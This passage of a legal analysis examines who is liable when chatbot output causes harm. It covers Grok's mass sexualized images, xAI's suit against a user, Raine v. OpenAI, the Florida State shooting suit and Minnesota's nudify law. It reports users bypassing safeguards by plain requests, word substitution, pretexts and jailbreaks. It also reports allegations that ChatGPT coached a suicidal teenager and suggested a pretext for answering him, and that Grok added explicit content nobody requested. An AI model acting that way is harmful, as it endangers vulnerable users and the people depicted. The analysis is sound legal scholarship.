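The indemnity clause is the most unusual part of the case. As Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains, xAI argues that Harwood must pay the company's costs from his victims' lawsuits. The victims would lose nothing, because they could still claim from xAI, which would then try to recover the money from him. The clause is therefore worth only as much as the user can pay. If a court awarded victims $1 million against the company and the user had $20,000, the company would still bear $980,000.

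Harwood would also have some defenses. If Texas law governs the contract, xAI may have trouble recovering for its own negligence, because the Texas Supreme Court held in 1987 that one party must pay for the other's negligence only if the contract specifically says so. He could also argue, as Skaggs and Rose did, that the sign-up page never gave him proper notice. The California rulings do not bind a Texas court. Harwood had several chances to see the notice because he opened several accounts, but that may not help xAI much if the page was the same each time. The April 2026 terms also do not obviously apply to anything he did before his arrest in February.

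To show that it takes abuse seriously, xAI pleaded that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse material, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. That is more than 370 reports a day up to the filing, and about 300 for each arrest. The figures do not separate images that Grok generated from ones that users uploaded, so they do not measure how often the safeguards failed. They do show that xAI was looking for abuse and that by July it knew of abuse on a large scale, which will make it difficult to call any later case a surprise.

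Mike Masnick replies in his Techdirt article that xAI is suing a user for using the tool in a way the company made possible. He points to the weeks around New Year when Grok was making pictures of people, including children, in bikinis on request. Musk asked it for such a picture of himself and called the result "perfect", although he later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal material would "suffer consequences". Pandit and colleagues cite the same episode as an example of a provider insisting that only users are responsible.

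A man's request for a joke picture of himself does little to excuse child abuse material, and Masnick's criticism doesn't rebut the claim that Harwood broke the terms. The criticism concerns xAI's own share of the blame, which matters if the company wants Harwood to pay for all of it. Stanciuc notes that xAI is defending several suits over whether the developer is responsible for what its users make, including one in London's High Court. When the July reports appeared, no court had ruled on any of xAI's allegations against Harwood.

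### Microsoft's suit against sellers of access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used stolen customer credentials to access its Azure OpenAI image service, built software that evaded the service's filters, and sold access to others. In February 2025, it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

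Microsoft relied largely on laws that apply whether or not the defendant has accepted any terms, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against unauthorized access to computers. People who break in with someone else's credentials cannot escape such a claim by showing that the sign-up page was badly designed. The approach also focuses on people who supply a bypass to many others, and stopping one seller may prevent more harm than suing one customer.

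The same statutes would be much harder to use against Harwood, the man or the researcher if each used their own account. The company's claim would then depend mainly on the contract, so a developer that wants to enforce its acceptable-use clause against ordinary users has to start with a sign-up page they cannot miss.

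## Testing the claim that the user misused the product

A company can sue a user who breaks its terms, but the breach is no defense against a claim by someone the output has hurt, or by their family. To answer that claim, the developer needs an argument from tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. In one such argument, the misuse defense, the company says the harm came from a use of the product that it neither intended nor could foresee. Hardly anyone suggests that developers intend their chatbots to help with a killing, so the dispute is mostly about what they could foresee.

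### Duty, defect and cause

A negligence claimant must first show that the company owed a duty of care. Anyone whose own conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes one, but American law seldom requires people to protect a stranger from someone else unless a special relationship exists. In the best-known exception, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Claimants in chatbot cases therefore say that the company released a dangerous product, while companies say that they had no duty to prevent a stranger's crime.

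The claimant must next show that the company was careless or, in a strict liability claim, that its product was defective. California courts use two tests of defective design, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Under this second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the risks do not outweigh the benefits.

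American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), some courts avoid the general question and ask whether a particular feature works like the things that product liability law already covers, such as warnings, defaults and safeguards. A claimant can then argue that a weak filter is a design defect without proving that ChatGPT as a whole is a product.

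Causation comes last and has two parts. The claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the company's fault, which is difficult if the user could have found the same information with a search engine. The claimant must also show that nothing the user did afterwards broke the chain between the fault and the harm.

A misuse defense does not apply to some claims. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a health nonprofit's chatbot for people with eating disorders, which told a person with anorexia how to cut calories. People who asked that chatbot for help were using it for its stated purpose.

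### When a deliberate act breaks the chain

A deliberate crime by another person often counts as a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability. Older American decisions usually treated suicide the same way. The main exception is for acts that the defendant should have guarded against. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that many courts follow, a third person's act, even a crime, does not relieve the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that leaves its room locks broken can still be liable for harm caused by a burglar.

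Similar reasoning applies to foreseeable misuse, which is wrong use that a careful maker should expect and guard against. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager poured cologne on a lit candle to scent it, and the flames burned a friend standing nearby. Maryland's highest court restored a jury's verdict for the friend. The maker could be liable if it should have foreseen that its flammable cologne might come near a flame, even if it could not have foreseen someone using it to scent a candle.

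By the same reasoning, a developer need not foresee the wording of a particular jailbreak if it could foresee that users would seek a certain kind of harmful output and that some would get it. The comparison is imperfect because the teenager meant no harm and had no safeguard to defeat. A user who spends weeks building a new jailbreak has planned the act and overcome a precaution, both of which the law usually holds against an intervening wrongdoer. Henderson and colleagues had that sort of user in mind when they suggested that an elaborate jailbreak may be a superseding cause.

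Under California's standard jury instruction for product cases, misuse is a complete defense only if the company proves that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the only cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the user's fault can still reduce what the company pays.

### What a safeguard proves

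A developer that trains its model to refuse questions about suicide must have expected users to ask them. A filter for a given kind of request, a ban on it in the terms of use, and a record of earlier refusals are evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse. The record of refusals is the most specific, because it can show that the developer's systems had already flagged this user's requests as dangerous.

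Developers can fairly reply that the same safeguard shows they took care, and that if every precaution helped the claimant, companies would be safer taking none. A similar concern about repairs is part of the reason for Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally stops a claimant from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies will not hesitate to make them. The rule does not cover safeguards that existed before the injury. California's version is narrower, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict product liability.

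Both sides can be right, because foreseeability and care are separate questions. A safeguard's existence helps prove that the company foresaw the misuse, and its quality helps show whether the company took reasonable care. Leaving the safeguard out would not help the company much, since the test includes what a careful maker should have foreseen, and a company with no suicide filter would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the subject coming up.

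In the suits over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, both sides could use the number of times ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there in February 2026 and then herself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss claims by victims, relatives and the province. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help over 500 times. The company also denies having the duty that *Tarasoff* imposes on psychotherapists.

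The 1,800 refusals are impressive evidence about the model, although they do not show how many similar requests it answered. They also raise the question of why the company did not do more after its model had refused one person so many times. OpenAI answers with its argument about duty. If the company had no duty to act on what its systems recorded, the number of warnings hardly matters.

### Raine v. OpenAI

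The fullest statement of the misuse defense so far comes from the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims, including strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT coached Adam on a method and offered to help write a suicide note.

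Two of the family's allegations bear directly on foreseeability and design. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide, and that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but did not cut off conversations about self-harm. The comparison with copyright suggests that a safer design was available. OpenAI could reply that recognizing a request for song lyrics is easier than judging whether a teenager is in danger.

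The parents' *First Amended Complaint* keeps the strict liability and negligence claims and adds a history of the safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI's guidelines once required ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, the company instructed the chatbot not to quit such conversations. If so, OpenAI had foreseen the danger and then withdrawn a precaution against it. The change could still have been reasonable if abruptly refusing to talk to people in crisis also puts them at risk, which a jury would need expert evidence to decide.

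OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), its lawyers wrote that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. They also cited the more than 100 times it had directed him to seek help. In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company blamed Raine's own misuse, including "unforeseeable use", to the extent that anything else caused the death.

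In its answer, OpenAI also relies on its terms of use. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says Raine broke three rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also cited a clause under which users agree not to rely on output as their only source of factual information. That clause has little to do with the family's case, because they allege that the chatbot encouraged and helped their son, not that he believed a false statement.

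OpenAI will find it hard to call Raine's use unforeseeable when its own rules prohibited what he allegedly did. It has a stronger argument, reported by The Decoder, that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. However, a disguised purpose is only the second of the five grades of elicitation, and the parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a pretext under which it could answer. If the logs confirm that, OpenAI will struggle to call the pretext extraordinary. Raine's age also matters, because American courts usually judge a minor's conduct against that of a reasonable child of the same age, intelligence and experience.

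The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". His reply amounts to a claim that the boy did not misuse the product, because it worked as its makers had designed it.

OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which California's Supreme Court held that pastors who counseled a young man had no duty to prevent his suicide. The parents can answer that they are suing over a commercial product that allegedly gave harmful advice, and that nobody accused the pastors of giving such advice.

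No court has decided between these accounts. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', under one judge. OpenAI supported the petition, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing over the death of a woman killed by Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then killed himself. The order also paused the cases and barred challenges to the pleadings until a coordination trial judge took over.

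The order did not address fault. In May, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) described the coordinated suits as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. More suits have followed, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several families, announced in October. By early December there were no reports of a trial date in *Raine* or of a ruling on the misuse defense.

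### The Florida State University suit

OpenAI's main argument in the Florida State case is that it did not know what the user was planning. Vandana Joshi sued in May 2026 over the death of her husband, Tiru Chabba, one of two people killed in the April 2025 shooting. Her *Complaint* names the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner, as a defendant alongside the OpenAI companies. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) lists claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it.

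According to PBS, state authorities say ChatGPT gave the gunman information about when and where to attack and what weapon to use. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says the chatbot gave only publicly available information, according to KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting*. This defense concerns causation, because if he could easily have learned the same things elsewhere, the answers may have made no difference. But a chatbot that gathers scattered facts into advice for one person may help an attacker more than a search engine would.

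None of these reported allegations involves a jailbreak. They describe a man who asked questions and got answers, which is the first grade of elicitation, so OpenAI can't blame him for bypassing a safeguard. Law360 reports that in its September 2026 motion to dismiss, OpenAI instead argues that it lacked knowledge and had no duty to warn.

Joshi's argument about what OpenAI knew rests partly on ChatGPT's memory. According to CyberScoop, she alleges that the chatbot could recall earlier conversations with Ikner, and that OpenAI should have recognized a threat in hundreds of chats taken together. The court may have to decide whether a company counts as knowing what its software can retrieve. If no employee read the chats, OpenAI can deny actual knowledge, but a claimant in a negligence case can also rely on what a careful company would have found out.

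In October, Joshi told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She has some support from an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, over a teenager's death. Bloomberg Government reports that the judge in that case rejected a First Amendment defense and let most of the claims proceed. That ruling does not bind Joshi's judge because it came from a different court. It also came early in the case and did not decide whether Character.AI was at fault.

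In August, a survivor of the shooting filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). By early December, there were no reports of a decision on the motion to dismiss Joshi's suit.

### The state attorneys general

State attorneys general can sue over deceptive business practices without proving that a particular answer injured a particular person. Florida's attorney general was the first to sue OpenAI, in June 2026, and alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

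Eight more states filed complaints on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages, and that many of the claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta over social media. Because the complaints share so much text, they are weaker evidence of a pattern than eight independent investigations would be.

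In November California accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and called the company a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as health or safety. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company endangered the public. Oregon is seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion in its own suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

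The main claims in these suits concern inadequate safeguards, danger to young people and what OpenAI told the public. They do not depend on whether any user bypassed a safeguard. Evidence of easy bypasses could still help the states, because a company that advertises a protection as reliable while knowing that users routinely defeat it may be deceiving its customers. Anyone citing one of these suits on jailbreaks should first check that the state's complaint specifically mentions them, since it may allege only that safeguards were weak.

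### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive would make it difficult for a developer to reduce its liability by blaming someone else's jailbreak. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 directive. Companies often update their models, so lawyers will probably dispute whether the new rules cover a model released before that date and substantially changed after it.

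Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable use". The directive's introductory text says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behavior of children. A child giving a chatbot a false reason for a question may well qualify, while an adult buying a purpose-built jailbreak probably does not. Even in the adult's case, the developer would still have to meet any safety requirements the law imposes on the model.

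Under Article 13, a company stays fully liable to the injured person when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, although national law may let the company recover some of the money from the third party. If the injured person was also at fault, a court may reduce or remove the company's liability. The 1985 directive contained much the same two rules, so the important change for chatbots is that software is now plainly covered.

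The third-party rule helps a claimant only after a court has found a defect. In Europe, therefore, a developer would do better to argue that a model which produces harmful output only under an extraordinary attack is as safe as the public can expect. If it loses that argument, the user's malice does not reduce its liability to an injured third party. The developer also cannot rely on its terms of use, because Article 15 forbids contracts that limit or exclude liability to the injured person.

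The directive would not help the neighbor in the invented case, because Article 6 does not cover loss of reputation. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and loss of data.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose a user jailbreaks a model and uses the output to injure a third party who did nothing wrong, causing a $1,000,000 loss. A jury puts 70% of the fault on the user, who has no money, and 30% on the developer, which has plenty. Comparative fault divides the loss among those at fault by their percentage shares, but another rule determines who bears the user's unpaid share.

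Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint liability, the injured person can collect the full amount from either defendant, and the one who pays can then seek a contribution from the other. In ordinary fault-based claims in California, liability is joint for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and several for non-economic losses, such as pain. The last row assumes that $400,000 of the loss is economic.

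| Rule | The developer pays | The third party never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| Joint liability | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| California's mixed rule | $580,000 | $420,000 |

In the California row, the developer pays all $400,000 of the economic loss and 30% of the other $600,000. Under joint liability, the developer gets a $700,000 claim against the user, but the claim is worthless because the user has no money. The amount the third party recovers therefore varies by up to $700,000 depending on the rule, even though the jury assigns blame the same way in every row.

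Some American courts refuse to let a careless defendant shift part of the loss to a deliberate wrongdoer. Florida normally uses several liability, but its Supreme Court made an exception in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a case about a man shot in a store's parking lot. The court held that negligent defendants could not reduce their share by pointing to an intentional crime that was a foreseeable result of their negligence. Florida's legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023. If the *Merrill Crossings* rule still applies to other defendants and Joshi wins on negligence, OpenAI may be unable to shift most of the loss to Ikner.

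Suppose the injured person is the user. The loss is still $1,000,000, and the jury still assigns 70 percent of the fault to the user and 30 percent to the developer. California applies pure comparative fault, even in strict product liability cases, so the user recovers $300,000. Many other states bar claimants who were more at fault than the defendant, so the user recovers nothing. Florida adopted such a bar for most negligence claims in 2023. A few states still refuse compensation to anyone whose negligence contributed to their own injury.

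Joint liability makes no difference here, because the developer is the only defendant. When a family sues over a user's death, courts generally reduce the family's damages by the user's share of the fault. In *Raine*, the misuse defense could therefore greatly reduce what OpenAI owes even if it fails as a complete defense. A jury that found the company 30% responsible for a $1,000,000 loss would award $300,000, while a jury that thought a 16-year-old in crisis bore no real fault could award the full amount.

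### Whether the developer can be guilty of a crime

A developer could be guilty of a crime after a user jailbreaks its model, but the jailbreak makes the crime harder to prove. An accomplice generally has to intend to help, and a safeguard that the user had to defeat suggests that the developer did not. The developer may know that some users will get through without wanting them to. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), a civil suit that depended on the law of aiding and abetting, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's claim against American gun makers. Mexico alleged that they kept supplying dealers although they knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, and the court held that this was not enough to show aiding and abetting.

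A company that removes the safeguard itself cannot rely on the argument that the user misused the product. The conviction of Alien Chat's developers, who had configured the bypass for their users, therefore offers little guidance on the responsibility of a developer whose users found one on their own.

Some crimes do not require intent. In California, a person can commit involuntary manslaughter by causing a death through a lawful act done "without due caution and circumspection", though prosecutors must prove a much worse failure than ordinary carelessness. In the United Kingdom, an organization can commit corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how its senior managers run its activities causes a death. A prosecutor might try such a charge if executives knew that users were getting lethal advice through a public jailbreak and left it working for months. The prosecutor would still have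 to prove that the failure caused the death, despite the user's own deliberate act.

Civil claimants have begun to use criminal statutes without waiting for a prosecution. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the first eight suits in the California group plead negligence per se, which lets a claimant use the violation of a statute to show carelessness. All four cite the state's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites manslaughter. The claimants have a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor would, but the word "deliberately" in the suicide statute means they must still show intent. They will struggle to show that the company helped deliberately if the user got the output only by defeating a safeguard.

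## Sexual images made on request, and laws aimed at the provider

Around New Year 2026, users of X asked Grok in public replies to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the pictures in the same threads. Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X, said the users were responsible. Outsiders have seen only excerpts of the private conversations at issue in the suits over chatbot deaths, but these requests were public, so researchers could check how hard users had to work to get the images.

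### Three million images in 11 days

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photos with Grok. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

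The widely quoted figure of three million sexualized images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly over 11 days. A table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* lists 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, or 65%, which scales up to 3,002,712. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images of people who appeared to be children, which scales up to about 23,000.

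If the images were classified correctly, the sampling error in the main figure is only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children has a proportionally wider range, from about 19,000 to 28,000, because it is based on 101 pictures.

The definition matters more, because the group counted any picture of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not analyze the original photos or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. If a woman asked for a picture of herself in a swimsuit on a beach, it would count, and so might an edit to a photo that already showed a bikini. It is therefore unknown how many of the three million sexualized images were made with the consent of the people shown.

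Conger and her colleagues at The New York Times estimated a lower figure, 1.8 million, partly because they counted only images of women and covered only nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the research group AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in 53% of 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. Even by the lowest estimate, about two-fifths of the images Grok posted were sexualized.

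Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Of the mentions that were replies, 97.5% were replies to somebody else's post. That figure includes people who only wanted a fact checked, so it doesn't measure consent, but it suggests few users were editing pictures they had posted themselves.

### Plain requests or "adversarial hacking"

In early January, an X spokesperson echoed Musk's warning to users, telling reporters that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to TechSpot. The comparison with uploading leaves out the provider's part, since Grok made these pictures itself and posted them from its own account.

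The warning also covered only illegal content. In many places it was probably lawful to make a realistic picture of a woman in a bikini without asking her, and xAI's rules at the time may not have prohibited it either. Many of the users X warned may therefore have broken no rule, and in those cases blaming the user leaves nobody responsible.

Musk gave a different explanation on 14 January, writing on X that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes have unexpected results, which xAI would fix. Such hacking would be a purpose-built jailbreak, the fourth of the five grades of elicitation.

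Most of the requests that researchers and reporters published were plain requests, the first grade. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that the feature worked with simple prompts such as "put her in a bikini". Bouchaud found that "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" were among the most common words in image requests, and also documented openly worded requests about teenagers that Grok fulfilled.

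None of these studies measured what share of the images came from circumvention, but the timing makes it a poor explanation for most of them. There seems to have been no safeguard against bikini pictures until mid-January. Output also rose 14-fold in the nine days after Musk's post, as one would expect if anyone could use the feature. "Adversarial hacking" may well explain some of the worst images, and xAI could use its logs to show which.

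*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that Grok's account had posted that xAI had "identified lapses in safeguards". This is weak evidence of what the company knew, because a chatbot will write an apology if a user asks for one. Musk's post is much better evidence, because once he had shared a bikini picture of himself with the whole network, xAI could hardly argue that it didn't foresee requests for similar pictures of other people.

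### What still got through

X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it added limits on undressing people in images, and said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and her colleagues found that Grok then largely stopped producing bikini pictures but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

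The best evidence on the following weeks comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The researchers collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and were able to analyze 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where Grok had granted an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person. One researcher reviewed every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analyzed. The share is 2.94% without the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

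The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the restrictions cut abuse from 65% to 3%. The campaign group counted images showing swimsuits regardless of who had asked for what, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests and excluded images that X or the user had already removed. A single person also made the final decision on each borderline case.

Even so, plain requests still worked more than a month after X announced its fix. About 42% of the confirmed cases included a request to remove clothing or otherwise expose more of the body. Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that users also replaced blocked words with others. Users have no reason to do this until there is a block, so circumvention probably accounts for a larger share of the later images than of the first three million.

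The study also suggests how much a provider could achieve by acting only against users. The 1,526 cases came from 839 people, and the nine most active accounted for about a fifth of them. If X had suspended each user immediately after their first case, and nobody had come back under a new name, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. The remaining 839 were first cases, which only a better safeguard could have stopped.

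### Regulators and police

Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* lists investigations by California, the European Commission, Ireland's Data Protection Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Act mainly covers services where people share content, so it applies more clearly to pictures posted on X than to those made privately in Grok's app.

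California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images. On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

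A platform accused of failing to assess risks cannot defend itself just by showing that its users behaved badly, since the duty exists largely because some users will. Opening an investigation does not mean the regulator has found that X or xAI broke the law, and anyone citing an investigation should check whether the regulator has since reached a decision.

Police have also arrested users, including Terry Harwood. In February, a UK law took effect that makes it a crime to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent. Typing the request can now be a crime, even if the user never shows anyone the result.

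### Suits by people in the pictures

The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists several suits against xAI. In *Doe 1 v. X.AI*, a class action in a California federal court, five children allege that users turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material with Grok. Two Arkansas families are suing over images of their daughters, who are under 15.

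The women's proposed class action is also in California, and the September ruling that kept it there did not address whether xAI is responsible for the images.

In a class action, evidence of jailbreaks could help xAI by supporting both the misuse defense and an argument that a court would have to examine separately how each picture was made. American courts generally let a damages claim proceed for a whole class only if the questions its members share outweigh the individual ones. The claimants therefore do better to focus on what was the same for everyone, such as the decision to release the feature without a working block.

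The British Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the High Court in June over fake sexualized images that users had made of her. She alleges, among other things, that Grok added explicit content that nobody had requested. If the logs confirm this, xAI cannot blame a user for eliciting that content. The user could still share responsibility for it, because they started the process and may have passed the picture on. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought that a developer would rarely be liable for a bad actor's misuse, but content that the model added by itself is hard to describe as misuse.

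According to the Minnesota memorandum, SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other claims. The sum is therefore not the company's estimate of what the Grok images alone will cost.

### What Minnesota's law forbids

Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to regulate the tool after hearing from three women whose trusted friend had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. The law took effect on 1 August 2026.

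The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that was not shown in the original. The result must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person. Intimate parts include the buttocks, inner thigh and breast, so an image can fall under the law without showing full nudity.

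Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not allow a user to nudify an image with it, and must not nudify an image for a user. Nobody may advertise a service that does either. The only exemption is for services that require a user's "technical skill", meaning substantial individual skill and judgment in controlling the output. This covers software like Photoshop, in which the user does most of the work.

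The person in the picture can sue for up to three times their actual losses, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use.

The law does not require that the provider knew about the image or was careless. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) called it "basically strict liability", because the provider can owe the penalty even if it tried to stop the use. The table compares the law with an ordinary negligence claim.

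| What the provider can show | Negligence claim | Minnesota's law |
|---|---|---|
| It did not know about the image | Helps, unless a careful company would have known | No defense |
| Its terms forbade the request | Little help against a third party, who never accepted them | No defense |
| Its safeguards were reasonable | Normally defeats the claim | No defense, though a court could set a lower penalty |
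| The user built an elaborate jailbreak | May break the chain of causation | No defense, unless the skill exemption applies |
| The person in the picture agreed | Normally defeats that person's claim | No exception in the ban |

If a million attempts fall under the law and one in 1,000 succeeds, the provider faces penalties of up to $500 million. A safeguard ten times better would reduce the maximum to $50 million, so the law rewards improvement, but the provider is still liable for any remaining failures. The ban also has no exception for testing. If a researcher tests a model on her own photo and the model nudifies it, the provider is exposed to a penalty.

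A provider might argue from the wording that it does not "allow" a use that it forbids and blocks. That would help a company that only supplies software, but Grok makes the image itself, and the ban on nudifying an image on a user's behalf does not contain the word "allow". A provider could also argue that its service "requires" technical skill if only someone able to build a new jailbreak can get such images from it. But the definition refers to skill in shaping the output, which is different from skill in defeating a filter. The argument would fail if the jailbreak was already public, because copying one takes almost no skill.

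The statute does not affect Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for content other people provide. Davis and Pampuch (2026) list this among the statute's provisions in *Act Summary*, written for the state's House of Representatives. Whether Section 230 covers an image that the provider's own model generated is a separate dispute.

### xAI's challenge and the state's reply

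xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It objects that providers can be liable for what users create even when they prohibit nudification, enforce the prohibition and have safeguards in place. As the state's memorandum quotes it, xAI calls this a "strict-liability regime with no scienter requirement", scienter being the legal term for guilty knowledge. xAI fears that such a rule will lead careful providers to block lawful pictures as well.

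Gizmodo reports that xAI's examples of pictures the law might cover without good reason include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a satirical image of the politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objects that the law bans pictures even when the person shown agreed to them.

The state does not deny that the law imposes liability without proof of knowledge. It replies that xAI's own count of suspended accounts and abuse reports proves how much the company knows. It argues in the memorandum that a company with those figures cannot "play the proverbial ostrich". This is a fair answer to xAI, but it is less convincing for a small developer whose well-built filter fails once, and the law treats both the same way.

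The state has a stronger argument, which is that users are often hard to catch. Criminal laws against users work only if the state can identify the person and that person is within its reach, and according to testimony before the legislature, more than half of victims do not know who made the images. Laws on removing images from the internet help only after somebody has found the images. The memorandum compares relying on such laws to putting out buckets in a flooding room without stopping the leak.

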